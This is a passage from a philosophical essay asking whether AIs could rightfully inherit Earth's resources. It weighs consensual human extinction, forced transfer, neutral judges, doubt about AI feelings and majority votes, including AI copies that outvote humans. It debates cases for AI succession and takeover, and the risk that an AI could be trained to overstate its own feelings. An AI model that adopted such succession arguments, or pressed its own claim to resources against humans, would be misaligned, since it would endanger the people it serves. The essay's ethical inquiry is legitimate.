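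The case for succession is strongest when nobody is killed. Suppose everyone freely accepted a long, rich life in return for having no children, and AIs inherited the Earth when the last human died. Nobody could complain of a forced sale. Humanity would still disappear, and Williams and Cohen give us some reason to keep it. But if every human agreed, it is hard to see who would have the right to stop them.

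If AIs did use force, the gain might go only to them. Economists who count total value would still count that gain, as they count a developer's profit. Claeys and Epstein also want the people who lose property to get a fair share of the gain. AIs could easily give people such a share in return for surplus energy, but they could not give one to people who died as a result of the transfer.

### Finding a neutral judge

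A human court and an AI court would each have a stake in the outcome. Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view to appeal to, though he allows that we might one day meet other creatures whose view of us we could respect. The AIs in this dispute could not fill that role, since they would be asking for the resources.

Any judge would also have trouble checking the claims. A court can assume that a homeowner has feelings, but it might not know whether an AI has any, and a company could train a system to report enormous pleasure.

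Doubt about whether AIs feel anything does not by itself protect humans, because a judge who put the chance at only 10% would still expect the transfer to produce 60 times as much well-being, using the figure of 600. A better reason for caution is that the judge could wait and learn more. AIs can still have the resources later if humans wrongly keep them for a century, but nobody may be able to bring humans back if they wrongly die out. *Epistle to the Successor*, a letter to a future AI, uses this kind of argument to ask it to spare humanity. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that people like Sutton are "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he would like to see this criminalized.

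Waiting means that some digital minds that might have lived never will, but if the resources will last a billion years, a century's delay wastes only a ten-millionth of them. Waiting does much more harm to digital minds that already exist and will die without more energy. A judge could share surplus energy with them while the larger question remained open.

### When a few people block the rest

Suppose nearly every country wants to let AIs mine the asteroids in return for cheap energy and new medicines, and a treaty gives each country a veto. One country refuses unless it gets half the benefits. This is close to an ordinary holdout, because one of many owners is blocking a deal that almost all of them want. It would be reasonable to let a large majority overrule that country, as long as its people got a fair share of the benefits and kept everything they needed to live.

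Suppose 99% of humans want to give AIs the whole Earth. The majority can give up their own land, and perhaps their own lives, but the other 80 million people would still need air, water and food. The AIs could leave them enough of the planet to live on. If that were impossible, the majority would be asking for the minority's deaths. A utilitarian might still agree to the transfer, but someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed for others' benefit would not. The land tests cannot settle this disagreement, because eminent domain takes only a person's property.

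The result of a vote would also depend on who could vote. If the digital minds that wanted the Earth could, a company could create ten billion copies and outnumber humanity. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of himself might have to share his vote with them. Even under that rule, the minds would be voting on their own offer, like the buyer with six of the ten plots.
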